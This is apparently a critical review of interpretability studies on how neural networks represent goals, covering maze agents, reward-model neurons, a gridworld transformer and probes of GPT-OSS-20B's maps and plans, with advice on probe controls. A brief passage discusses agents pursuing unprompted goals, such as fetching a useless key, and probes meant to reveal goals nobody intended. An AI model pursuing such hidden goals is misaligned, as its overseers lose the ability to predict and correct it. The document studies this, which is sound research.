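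The researcher built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. At each step of a run, the network received four versions of the picture that differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The researcher then averaged each channel's activations over its grid. The same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels, whereas a dedicated channel would have been active for only one.

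Over the run, each channel's four averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a. Correlation ignores constant gaps; for example, the readings 2, 4, 3 and 5, 7, 6 have a correlation of exactly 1. So each channel follows nearly the same course whatever the object is, and its averages for different objects differ mainly by the gaps between them.

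The correlations are weak evidence on their own. The four pictures differ in one small object and the agent makes the same moves in all of them, so most channels would vary together in almost any network. The gaps are more informative, but they might reflect only what the objects look like. A network that never used keys as targets would still produce different activations for a blue key and a green one.

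The researcher therefore tested an intervention in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time, following the order it had needed in training. The researcher then added the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Added to every activation | Object | Runs in which the agent collected it |
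|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.3 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.4 | gem | 12% |

Steering the agent towards the gem was hardest in late layers. The best result was 50% in the first layer, conv1a, compared with 3% in conv4a. The agent still navigated well after most of these edits, though at the extremes it more often collected nothing. Difference vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse were much less effective here.

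A level code should allow this kind of control, but the levels don't follow the order of the targets. If a higher level in conv4a meant a later target, adding to it should move the agent from blue to green to red, and subtracting should leave it on blue. Subtracting sent the agent to the red key instead. The researcher suggests that the signal may wrap around, and says it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object. Overlapping directions could also produce these results. Adding a constant to every activation shifts the activations along the direction (1, 1, 1, …), which could favour some targets over others if each target had its own direction.

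### Regions still to be visited

The researcher found a possible reason for the link between levels and targets by following the channels through whole games. Average activations rose sharply whenever the agent collected an object. In one conv4a channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end. It rose because the channel's grid had strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and when the agent collected an object, the activations around that object's position went to nearly zero.

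The researcher calls this spatial gating. On this account, a channel's average is low early in the game because many regions are still negative, and it rises as the agent clears them. Adding a positive number would then mimic a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. That would explain why +4.8 sends the agent to the green key, though it doesn't explain the red key at −5.8.

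To test the idea, the researcher clamped activations, or held them fixed, at zero. When the activations for three arms of the cross were clamped, the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of trials, even though every arm was still open. When the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped arms, whatever they contained. Clamping 13 of 32 channels was enough for the full effect, and leaving out just one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

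This is the study's best evidence, because zero is within the normal range of these activations. It shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the negative regions. But these regions mark places rather than objects. The same channels mark the way to a key or to the gem, so they work more like a shared map of where to go next than like four stored goals.

The researcher says the negative activations both mark regions of interest and suppress later objectives until their turn comes. The clamping result fits the first description better. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have made the agent more likely to go there, but it made the agent less likely to. The map also doesn't explain why the agent prefers the blue key. If negative values cover all four arms at the start, something else must cause that preference.

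An agent can also have separate mechanisms for particular goals instead of one map that works for any object. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for a general goal-pursuing mechanism to redirect in another small agent. The search found only reflexes specific to particular goals, and interventions could partly redirect them.

### Probes and autoencoders on the key collector

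The thesis also used linear probes to predict the current target and the direction of movement from each layer's activations. In the table, "conv" marks a convolutional layer and "fc" marks a later, fully connected layer. Each activation in a fully connected layer depends on the entire previous layer.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
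| target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The probe results only partly support the researcher's conclusion that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. Target accuracy does fall in the later layers, but direction accuracy is hardly better in fc2 than in conv3a and dips in between. The high target accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the next target in this game depends on which keys are left, so a probe could do well just by detecting the keys in the picture.

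In the first layer, a probe on the whole layer did no better than chance at identifying the current target, yet some single channels detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The researcher suggests that the network only later combines these signals into a form that a linear probe can read. But a probe on the whole layer could have used those channels and ignored the rest. Perhaps its training failed, or perhaps the two tests measured different things, since detecting a blue key isn't the same as detecting that it is the next target. Either way, the network seems to have dedicated units for objects in its first layer and shared units in later layers.

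If the shared channels were a mixture of overlapping directions, an SAE might have separated them into one feature per object. The researcher trained five SAEs on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels, but found no such features. In a maze with all four objects, the researcher then held one feature at different strengths at a single location. Depending on its strength, the same feature could redirect the agent to any of several objects, and so could a single channel of the original network.

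A level code would produce this result, and the researcher takes it as confirmation that the sharing is real. But the SAEs may not have been a hard enough test. They preserved the agent's performance almost perfectly (99.6% in conv4a and 102% in conv3a), and an SAE can do that by using many features at once, without separating anything. The steering results are also limited because, for both channels and SAE features, most successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. As the researcher acknowledges, such edits show how the weights respond to extreme values, which may not be how the agent chooses a target in an ordinary game.

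The same caution applies to the uniform offsets. The conv4a channel's average rises by 11.8 during a game, more than twice an offset of +4.8, but no real picture would shift every activation in a layer by the same amount. The study also covers only one game and one small network, and most of its results come from one of the 60 versions of that network saved during training. Spatial gating appeared in other versions too, but the roles of particular channels drifted.

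### Levels in language models

There is evidence for level codes in larger networks, but for topics rather than goals. Haider and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons twice, by their activation on positive film reviews and on negative ones. More than 60% of the neurons in the top 30% of one ranking were also in the top 30% of the other. Across several language models, a neuron's activations for one topic typically formed a bell curve, and in the highest-ranked neurons the curves for different topics had different means and overlapped little.

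The researchers therefore gave each topic a range within each neuron, from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about that topic. They compared setting neurons to zero on every input with setting them to zero only when the activation fell within the topic's range. If activation levels encode the topic, the narrower edit should reduce performance on the chosen topic just as much without affecting the others.

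In GPT-2, restricting the edit to certain ranges of neuron activation reduced its effect on other categories. On a task with 14 categories of encyclopedia article, setting half of a late layer's neurons to zero on every input lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points for the chosen category and 15 points for the others. The restricted edit lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, both edits removed almost all accuracy on the chosen category, but accuracy on the others also fell, by 91 points with the full edit and 66 with the restricted one. Haider and colleagues found that using ranges also helped with SAE features, which suggests that training an SAE doesn't always separate different activation levels into different features.

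### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

Researchers can choose which objectives to train into a reward model and then look for them. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards responses that people prefer. The reward model takes no actions, so what it learns is closer to a value than to a drive. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models on preferences for helpful responses, some on preferences for harmless ones and some on both. They started from six language models and trained each combination of language model and preference data three times, for a total of 54 reward models.

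The 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpfulness data and the top 10% on harmlessness data overlapped by about 50%. Randomly drawn sets with the same proportion of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30%. This chance level is probably so high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers.

High average activation is a loose criterion, though. The helpful and harmless models started from the same language model, and a neuron active on nearly all text would be selected for both even if it had little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness. Random draws don't control for that. A reward model trained for an unrelated objective would have been a better comparison.

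The researchers next ablated neurons (set them to zero) in the models trained on both objectives. Ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating neurons selected for only one objective never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. The shared neurons clearly affect performance, but ablating neurons that are active on all tasks would also lower accuracy.

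In the more specific patching experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from either the helpful model or the harmless model. If these neurons carry information that both objectives need, such as what a response is about, the two patches should change the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. If the objectives use the neurons in incompatible ways, the patches should have opposite effects. They scored each comparison +1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 if neither patch had an effect.

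On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.5. If every patch had some effect, this means that the two patches worked in opposite directions three times out of four. Randomly chosen neurons and neurons selected for only one objective both averaged +0.375, so the conflict was specific to the shared neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.039, compared with 0.088 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to be much evidence of a conflict.

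The researchers also argue that each objective's neurons suppress the other objective. When they ablated the helpfulness neurons in the helpful model, its accuracy on harmlessness tasks rose by about 5 points. Some of this gain may simply come from damage to the model. On one set of dangerous requests, the helpful model scored the refusal higher than the other response only 0.22% of the time before the ablation and about 14% of the time after it. Choosing at random would score 50%, so almost any damage would look like an improvement on these requests.

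An earlier paper, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar conflict in models that write responses. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one version of each of three language models for safety and another for helpfulness, by rescaling activations without changing the original weights. Each neuron should therefore have kept its role, which makes swapping activations between versions more reliable. The researchers then patched about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both objectives. In Llama 2, patching activations from the helpfulness version into the safety version raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. The reverse patch lowered the helpfulness version's harm score by 12.9 and its helpfulness score by 3.5. The other two models showed the same trade-off.

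Together, these studies are good evidence that two objectives can require different activations from the same neurons. They don't show whether the information lies in each neuron's activation level (a level code) or only in the pattern across thousands of neurons (overlapping directions). Both studies patched all the shared neurons at once, which would work in either case.

### Subgoals in a gridworld sequence model

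Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025) looked for goals in a network that had learned by imitation, without any reward. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the moves of expert agents on a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells. The experts visited the cells in a set order built from four possible subgoals, each a sequence of two particular colours. The training data didn't label the subgoals, so the network had to infer them from the experts' behaviour.

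Linear probes trained to predict the current subgoal at each of the transformer's six layers rose in accuracy from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Random guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. Accuracy was limited partly because an expert's first few moves often fit several subgoals, and the probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert went on. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell again near the output.

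Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could control the network through its subgoals. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U that changes a layer's activations from e to e + Ue, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. By switching between these matrices in the right order, they got the network to visit 12 cells in a sequence it had never seen, with a high success rate, although its training sequences had only six cells. Control worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal could still be decoded from later layers. They suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a particular move, so too few layers would remain after a late edit.

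The four controllers don't show that the network stores four separate goals, because the researchers supplied the list of subgoals and trained one matrix for each. Each matrix can also change every activation in the layer. The results are consistent with goals stored as overlapping directions, but neither the probes nor the controllers test single neurons, so dedicated units remain possible.

### Looking for "the goal neuron"

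Researchers have found units dedicated to particular objects, in the mouse's cheese channels and in the first layer of the key collector, but they can misread these units when looking for goal neurons. The mouse has 11 cheese channels and probably other cheese-seeking mechanisms, so ablating one channel might change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had no role. In the key collector, a channel that detects the blue key will respond to it whether or not the agent is going there, so the channel's activity doesn't show that the key is the agent's current goal.

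The evidence for level codes is good for topics in GPT-2 and suggestive for targets in the key collector. If goals share a unit in this way, separate searches for blue, green and red neurons will find the same unit, and a researcher who searches only for blue will mislabel it as a blue neuron. Replacing the unit's activation with its average, a common alternative to setting it to zero, doesn't solve the problem either, because in the invented example with levels 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, which means green. A researcher would have to test the unit with every candidate target and over a range of values, and the number of units found would be weak evidence of the number of goals.

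The results from the reward models, the safety-trained language models and the gridworld model are consistent with overlapping directions, though none of these experiments was designed to identify them. If goals are stored this way, a search for individual neurons would find many that each have a small effect on several goals. Looking for a direction would work better, but removing one goal's direction can still weaken the others. In the invented example, removing blue's direction shortens the patterns for green and red by 13%.

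## What can be read from a language-model agent about its goal?

Unlike the mouse and the key collector, which learned their goals from reward, a language-model agent usually receives its goal in a prompt. Researchers then know which goal to look for and can check how much of it shows up in the activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out its thinking before answering.

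### Steering through text grids

The model moves an agent through a grid written as text. A # is a wall, an underscore is open space, A is the agent's position and G is the goal. The prompt defines these symbols and instructs the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, and the model outputs up, down, left or right. It then gets a new prompt with the updated grid and no record of its earlier moves. The researchers made sure every cell was exactly one token, the unit in which language models process text.

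Because the whole grid is visible, a standard search algorithm can find the shortest routes. A move is optimal if it lies on a shortest route, and the model's accuracy is the share of its moves that are optimal. Arghal and colleagues also tried partly hidden grids, but on these GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Failures like these make it hard to tell whether an agent lacks the goal or the skill to reach it.

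The main test used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with six wall densities. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. The 66.6% is still far above chance, since only one of the four moves is optimal at any point in such a maze. In an open grid two moves are often optimal, so random moves would be optimal up to about half the time.

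The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder. As Arghal, Chen and colleagues explain in *Introducing Project Telos*, an earlier post about the project, an agent might have confused the goal with the place where the goal used to be, much like the mouse, and would then keep going there after the grid had turned. GPT-OSS-20B didn't do this, and its success rate, accuracy and other measures did not differ significantly on the altered grids.

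A milder bias, such as the model doing slightly better with the goal on its right, might still not show up in the average. If the original grids had the goal on either side equally often, mirroring them would help in some and hurt in others, and the average would hardly change. A more sensitive test would check, for each grid, whether the model's moves change in the same way as the grid. The altered grids also kept the same text format, and format can matter a great deal. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's Gemini fell by a factor of two to five when it received the same mazes in visual form instead of as tokens.

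### A key with nothing to open

Arghal and colleagues next added a key, a second object that looks like a goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocks the way, so the agent has to fetch the key first. In a second set, there is no door and the key is useless. In a third, two equally short routes lead to the goal, and one of them has a useless key on it. Each grid in the third set has a twin without the key.

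| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| useless key | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | none present |

The model handles the key well as a subgoal, but it also goes for the key when there is no door to unlock. In those grids, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

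That 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A random move would bring the agent closer to any given object perhaps half the time, and a move away from the goal may be even more likely to bring it closer to an object off to the side. Only about 3% of the model's moves in these grids were non-optimal, so the figure also comes from a small sample. It is also unclear how often the agent would have crossed the key's square if the key hadn't been there.

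The two-route grids are better evidence. A model with no preference would take the key's route about half the time, but the model took the key's route in 67.3% of roughly 100 runs, well above that. However, a model that tends to go right before it goes up might favour one route even with no key on either. The twin grids could settle this, but the researchers report only that the paths with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, not how often the model took the same route once the key was gone. The success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4%, a difference of about four runs in a hundred that could easily be chance.

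Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations the model learned in training. Keys usually mean progress in games, and the prompt doesn't fully suppress that association. If they are right, the model has something like a second goal that nobody gave it and that appears only when a key is in sight. This would resemble the contextually activated influences that shard theorists describe.

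An alternative explanation is that the model may fetch the key because the prompt seems to call for it. The version printed for these experiments explains how keys and doors work, and a passage marked "Important" states that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. The sample grid contains a key, and every prompt ends with a line stating whether the agent is carrying one.

Two changes to the prompt would help separate these explanations. The first keeps the rules but gives the key an unfamiliar name and symbol, which should weaken the pull toward the key if it comes from training. The second keeps the key but deletes the rules about it, which should weaken the pull if it comes from the prompt. The model's written reasoning might also help. If it refers to a door that isn't there, the model may be heading for the key because of a mistake about the grid rather than an attraction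 to keys. Arghal and colleagues have published their runs from the grids with and without the door, so others could investigate further.

### A map drawn from activations

To find out what the model represents about the grid, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. They took these activations from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer receives, adds to and passes on. This model has one such vector, with 2,880 activations, for every token. The researchers used the last three tokens before the model starts reasoning. These tokens are only formatting marks, so any information about the grid in their activations has to come from the model's processing of the earlier text.

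The probe takes these activations and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and outputs the cell's type: wall, open, agent, goal, or padding for positions outside a small grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a complete map. The main results come from layer 15, in the middle of the network.

A two-layer probe labelled about 70% to 76% of cells correctly, depending on grid size. A linear probe never did better than 39%. The two-layer probe may label some cells correctly without using information about the particular maze. In the sample grids in the prompts, the outer ring is almost all wall, and in a 7-by-7 grid the ring makes up 24 of the 49 cells. A probe given only the coordinates and grid size could label nearly all of those cells correctly.

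The goal is more informative, since a probe can't guess its position from the coordinates. Recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels as goal, and precision is the share of cells labelled as goal that really are. Arghal and colleagues' conference poster breaks the results down by size:

| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal recall | 99% | 93% | 83% | 94% | 87% |
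| goal precision | 30% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| likeliest goal cell is the true one | 80% | 52% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

Each grid has one goal, so these figures imply that the probe labels about three cells as goal in the smallest grids and about 12 in the largest. The extra cells lie close to the real goal. The cell the probe rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even in the largest grids.

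The researchers interpret the blur as a sign that the model represents the goal's location only roughly. But the probe's training also encourages blur. Goal cells are rare, so the researchers repeated them in the training data until they were as common as the most frequent cell type. This makes the probe label too many cells as goal in uncertain cases. When they trained a separate probe for each grid size, precision for the goal rose, and recall fell substantially on the larger grids. So the number of "goal" cells on a decoded map depends partly on how the researchers built the probe.

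### Is the map non-linear?

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. A follow-up study undercuts this. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, a paper by a team that includes two of the original researchers, point out that a linear probe with added coordinates can't adjust its reading to the cell in question. Its score for "goal" at the cell (x, y) is

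w·h + ax + by + c,

where h is the vector of activations and w, a, b and c are fixed once the probe is trained. The activations contribute w·h, which is the same for every cell in the grid. The difference between two cells' scores therefore depends only on their coordinates, and it is the same in every maze. To decide whether a cell holds the goal, a probe has to compare the cell's coordinates with the goal's, and a weighted sum can't make that comparison. The linear probe would have done badly even if the goal's row and column were each easy to read from h.

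Dimofte and colleagues also tested a linear probe on a simpler target in the same kind of grid, whether the goal lies to the left or right of the agent. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was right 88% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It read activations from the model's reasoning, at the 20 positions in each text where another readout gave the most probability to words about direction. A linear probe at random positions scored 79%. At least part of the information about the goal's location is therefore linearly decodable. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a linear readout recovers the map an agent has seen so far, in grids of 5 by 5 cells.

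A probe could succeed at predicting which side the goal is on by reading the agent's next move, though, because an agent with the goal on its left will often go left. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't isolate the goal from the plan. Their probes for the next move scored 80% (linear) and 86% (two layers) at the selected positions.

### After the model has reasoned

Arghal and colleagues repeated the map probe on activations from just after the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. For the goal, recall fell from 83% to 56% and precision from 15% to 4%, while recall for walls stayed at 68%. The researchers suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations so that they encode less about the layout of the grid and more about whatever matters for the next move.

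The drop is real but concerns only a few tokens. A transformer can attend to any earlier part of its text, including the grid in the prompt, so it doesn't need to keep a copy of the map at the end of its reasoning. Those tokens also still carry information about the goal. In a separate test, probes estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of 3.2 steps before reasoning and 2.7 after it. If the activations had lost this information, the error should have grown.

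### Decoding the next ten moves

The researchers also trained a decoder, a small transformer, to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same kinds of activations. They scored it by how often its first N predicted moves all matched the agent's actual moves. Random guessing among four directions would score 0.25^N, which is 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

Arghal and colleagues had the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that no prediction could depend on an earlier one. A decoder that predicted one move at a time, using each prediction to make the next, could learn habits of movement, such as that an agent going right tends to keep going right. It could then do well by producing a plausible path, even if the activations held only the first move.

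The researchers' best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better before reasoning, when it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%. The researchers conclude that the activations hold a rough long-range plan at first and then narrow to the next move.

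The 7.3% accuracy is about 75 times the chance rate of 0.25^N, but random guessing is a very weak baseline. A decoder that could read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and predicted that the agent would continue in the same direction could do about as well. If the agent kept going straight 65% of the time at each step (an invented figure), this decoder would get all five moves right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ of the time, or 7.4%. A decoder that predicts all the moves together could still be relying on this strategy, because it can learn during training to output the same direction five times. A decoder that knew only the direction of the goal would have been a more demanding baseline.

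It is also unclear what a plan would be here. The model gets a new prompt and reasons anew at every step, so it can't carry out a plan it made five moves earlier. When the decoder predicts the fifth move, it is predicting how the model will respond to a prompt the model hasn't seen yet. The decoder may succeed because the model has planned a route and will plan the same one again, but information about where the goal is and how the model usually moves might be enough.

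The 66.5% after reasoning is low for a different reason. By then the model nearly always gives one move a probability close to 1, so a perfect readout of that decision would score close to 100%. Either the decoder misses information that is there, or the model retrieves the decision from its written reasoning a few tokens later, when it has to name the move.

### Mistakes that are right on the decoded map

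An agent that goes the wrong way may have the wrong goal or the wrong picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these with a measure they call recovery. They took each decoded map, worked out the best moves on it, and looked at the moves that were wrong on the true grid:

recovery = (moves wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map) / (all moves wrong on the true grid).

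Recovery averaged 57.9% across the five grid sizes. It was highest in grids with few walls (88.4%) and lowest in mazes (37.4%). The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Recovery would be above zero even if the decoded map had nothing to do with the model's beliefs. One or two of the four moves are usually right on any map, so a fair number of the moves that are wrong on the true grid would be right on a map with random errors. The researchers don't give a figure for such a map, but their appendix gives a helpful inverse measure, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. That share was 86.6% in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest.

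Combining both measures with the accuracy figures gives the approximate number of moves, out of 1,000, on which the two maps disagree:

| | 7 by 7 | 15 by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| right only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| right only on the true grid | 86 | 131 |

If the decoded map showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, its moves should fit the decoded map when that map conflicts with the true grid. In the small grids, the moves instead fit the true grid more than six times as often as the decoded map. In the large grids, they fit each equally often. The model made no mistakes in open grids, yet about 5% of its moves there were wrong on the decoded map. These errors in the map must come from the probe, or from inaccuracies in the activations that don't affect the model's choices.

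So the 57.9% is poor evidence that false beliefs explain the mistakes, though they may well explain some of them. To find out how many, one could shift the goal on the true grid by a step or two in a random direction, matching the probe's typical error, and count how many of the wrong moves would then be correct.

The researchers also argue from the blur in the decoded maps. They took the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal from these maps, and counted a move as right if it was optimal for any of them. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions can only raise the score, and the true grid had just one position each for the agent and the goal. A fairer comparison would have given the true grid several nearby positions as well.

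### Patching

None of this tests whether the model uses the information the probes decode. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test this with activation patching on 7-by-7 grids. They created pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids, and the model chose an optimal move in each. If the patched activations determine the model's choice, copying them from one grid into the model's run on the other should make it choose a move that is optimal in the first.

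They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, at four sets of tokens: the whole grid, only the cells that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning and those just after it. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token immediately before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure doesn't simply break the model.

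The researchers think the information is spread over many layers, so replacing it in one layer leaves enough of the original in the others. This is plausible, but patching all the layers does little to support it. Patching the grid's tokens at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and patching the last token before the answer at every layer copies the finished decision. Both patches would work in nearly any language model, whatever form its goal took, and neither narrows down where the goal's position is stored.

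Patching a single layer often changed the mouse's choice at the fork. In GPT-OSS-20B, the map probe worked best at layer 15, but patching that layer alone at the tokens the probe had read had no effect. The decoded map is a goal-like representation, but these experiments don't show that it is a drive.

### The cell marked G

The map probe learned to recognise the cell containing a G. In every one of these grids, the prompt had also told the model to go to that cell, so the probe could not distinguish "this cell contains a G" from "this is my target". It might work just as well if the prompt told the model to stay away from G. Changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same would show whether the probe decodes the letter's position or the target's. In the grids with a useless key, researchers could also probe for the key's position and compare the runs in which the model fetched the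 key with those in which it didn't.

*Introducing Project Telos* describes a more ambitious use for such probes. An agent that seems incompetent might accurately represent its distance to some other target, and a probe that found this would reveal a goal nobody intended. The experiments so far have not tested for such a goal. Their probes recover the prompted goal's approximate location and, with moderate accuracy, what the agent will do next.

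Neither shows what the agent values. A model could represent the position of G because it is inclined to follow instructions or because it has learned to complete puzzles, and the map would be the same in both cases. A representation of value should also rank outcomes, which a location doesn't do. Luo and colleagues come closer with a linear readout that ranks the four possible moves, but only by their distance to the prompted goal. In 37.5% of the situations they tested with GPT-OSS-20B, the readout ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one.

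## When does a probe find a goal that is not there, or miss one that is?

The map probe on GPT-OSS-20B may have detected the letter G rather than a target, and the key collector's probe may have detected which keys were left. Both could have scored well on a network with no goal. A probe can also miss a goal that a network does have. Researchers can check for each of these errors, and many of the checks need little extra work because they reuse activations already recorded.

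### A probe that learns the task by itself

A probe has weights of its own, and with enough of them it can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for every word in a sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

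selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Arghal and colleagues' map probe had 1,024 hidden units, so a control task is especially useful there. For their plan decoder, they used a different check and varied its size. They argue that if the decoder were working out the route itself, a larger one should do better, but after reasoning, the two-layer decoder did better than the four-layer one. This check is weaker evidence than a control task, because they had only 3,000 runs to train on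 and the larger decoder may have overfitted.

A probe trained on a maze agent may memorise the mazes. If a researcher records many steps from each run and splits them at random, steps from the same maze appear in both the training and test data, so the probe can recognise the maze and recall its target. The researcher can test for this by giving each maze a random target and retraining the probe. High test accuracy on the random targets would show that the probe can memorise mazes. Holding out whole mazes for testing prevents the probe from relying on recall.

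Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in activations from one point of a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

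Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. If a network represents which word it is reading, it also gives the probe most of the information needed to predict the random tags. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing.

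### The answer is already in the picture

A network that sees the whole maze will retain much of that input in its later layers whether or not it has a goal. To check whether a probe is only reading this retained input, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input and see how much the activations add.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The researchers could assign these labels only after the game had ended, because they depend on the agent's later moves. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board. Adding the neighbouring squares to the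 input helped the probes on the board considerably but the probes on the activations hardly at all, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

A probe on a network's activations may do only slightly better than one on the raw input. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the activations of artificial networks to predict what a fruit fly will do, from data 8 to 15 seconds beforehand. The best set of activations reached an accuracy of 0.821, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but the raw input reached 0.791 even with vision and smell set to zero. Without that second comparison, 0.821 would look like a strong result for the network.

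A linear probe on raw pixels is often too weak a baseline, though, because recognising a key may take a step of processing that any convolutional network provides, trained or not. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares its agents with three baselines: using the raw observation, using a randomly initialised network, and learning the new task from scratch.

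### Dead salmon

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible findings from networks with random weights.

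They propose a test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score T, such as the probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole procedure on B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

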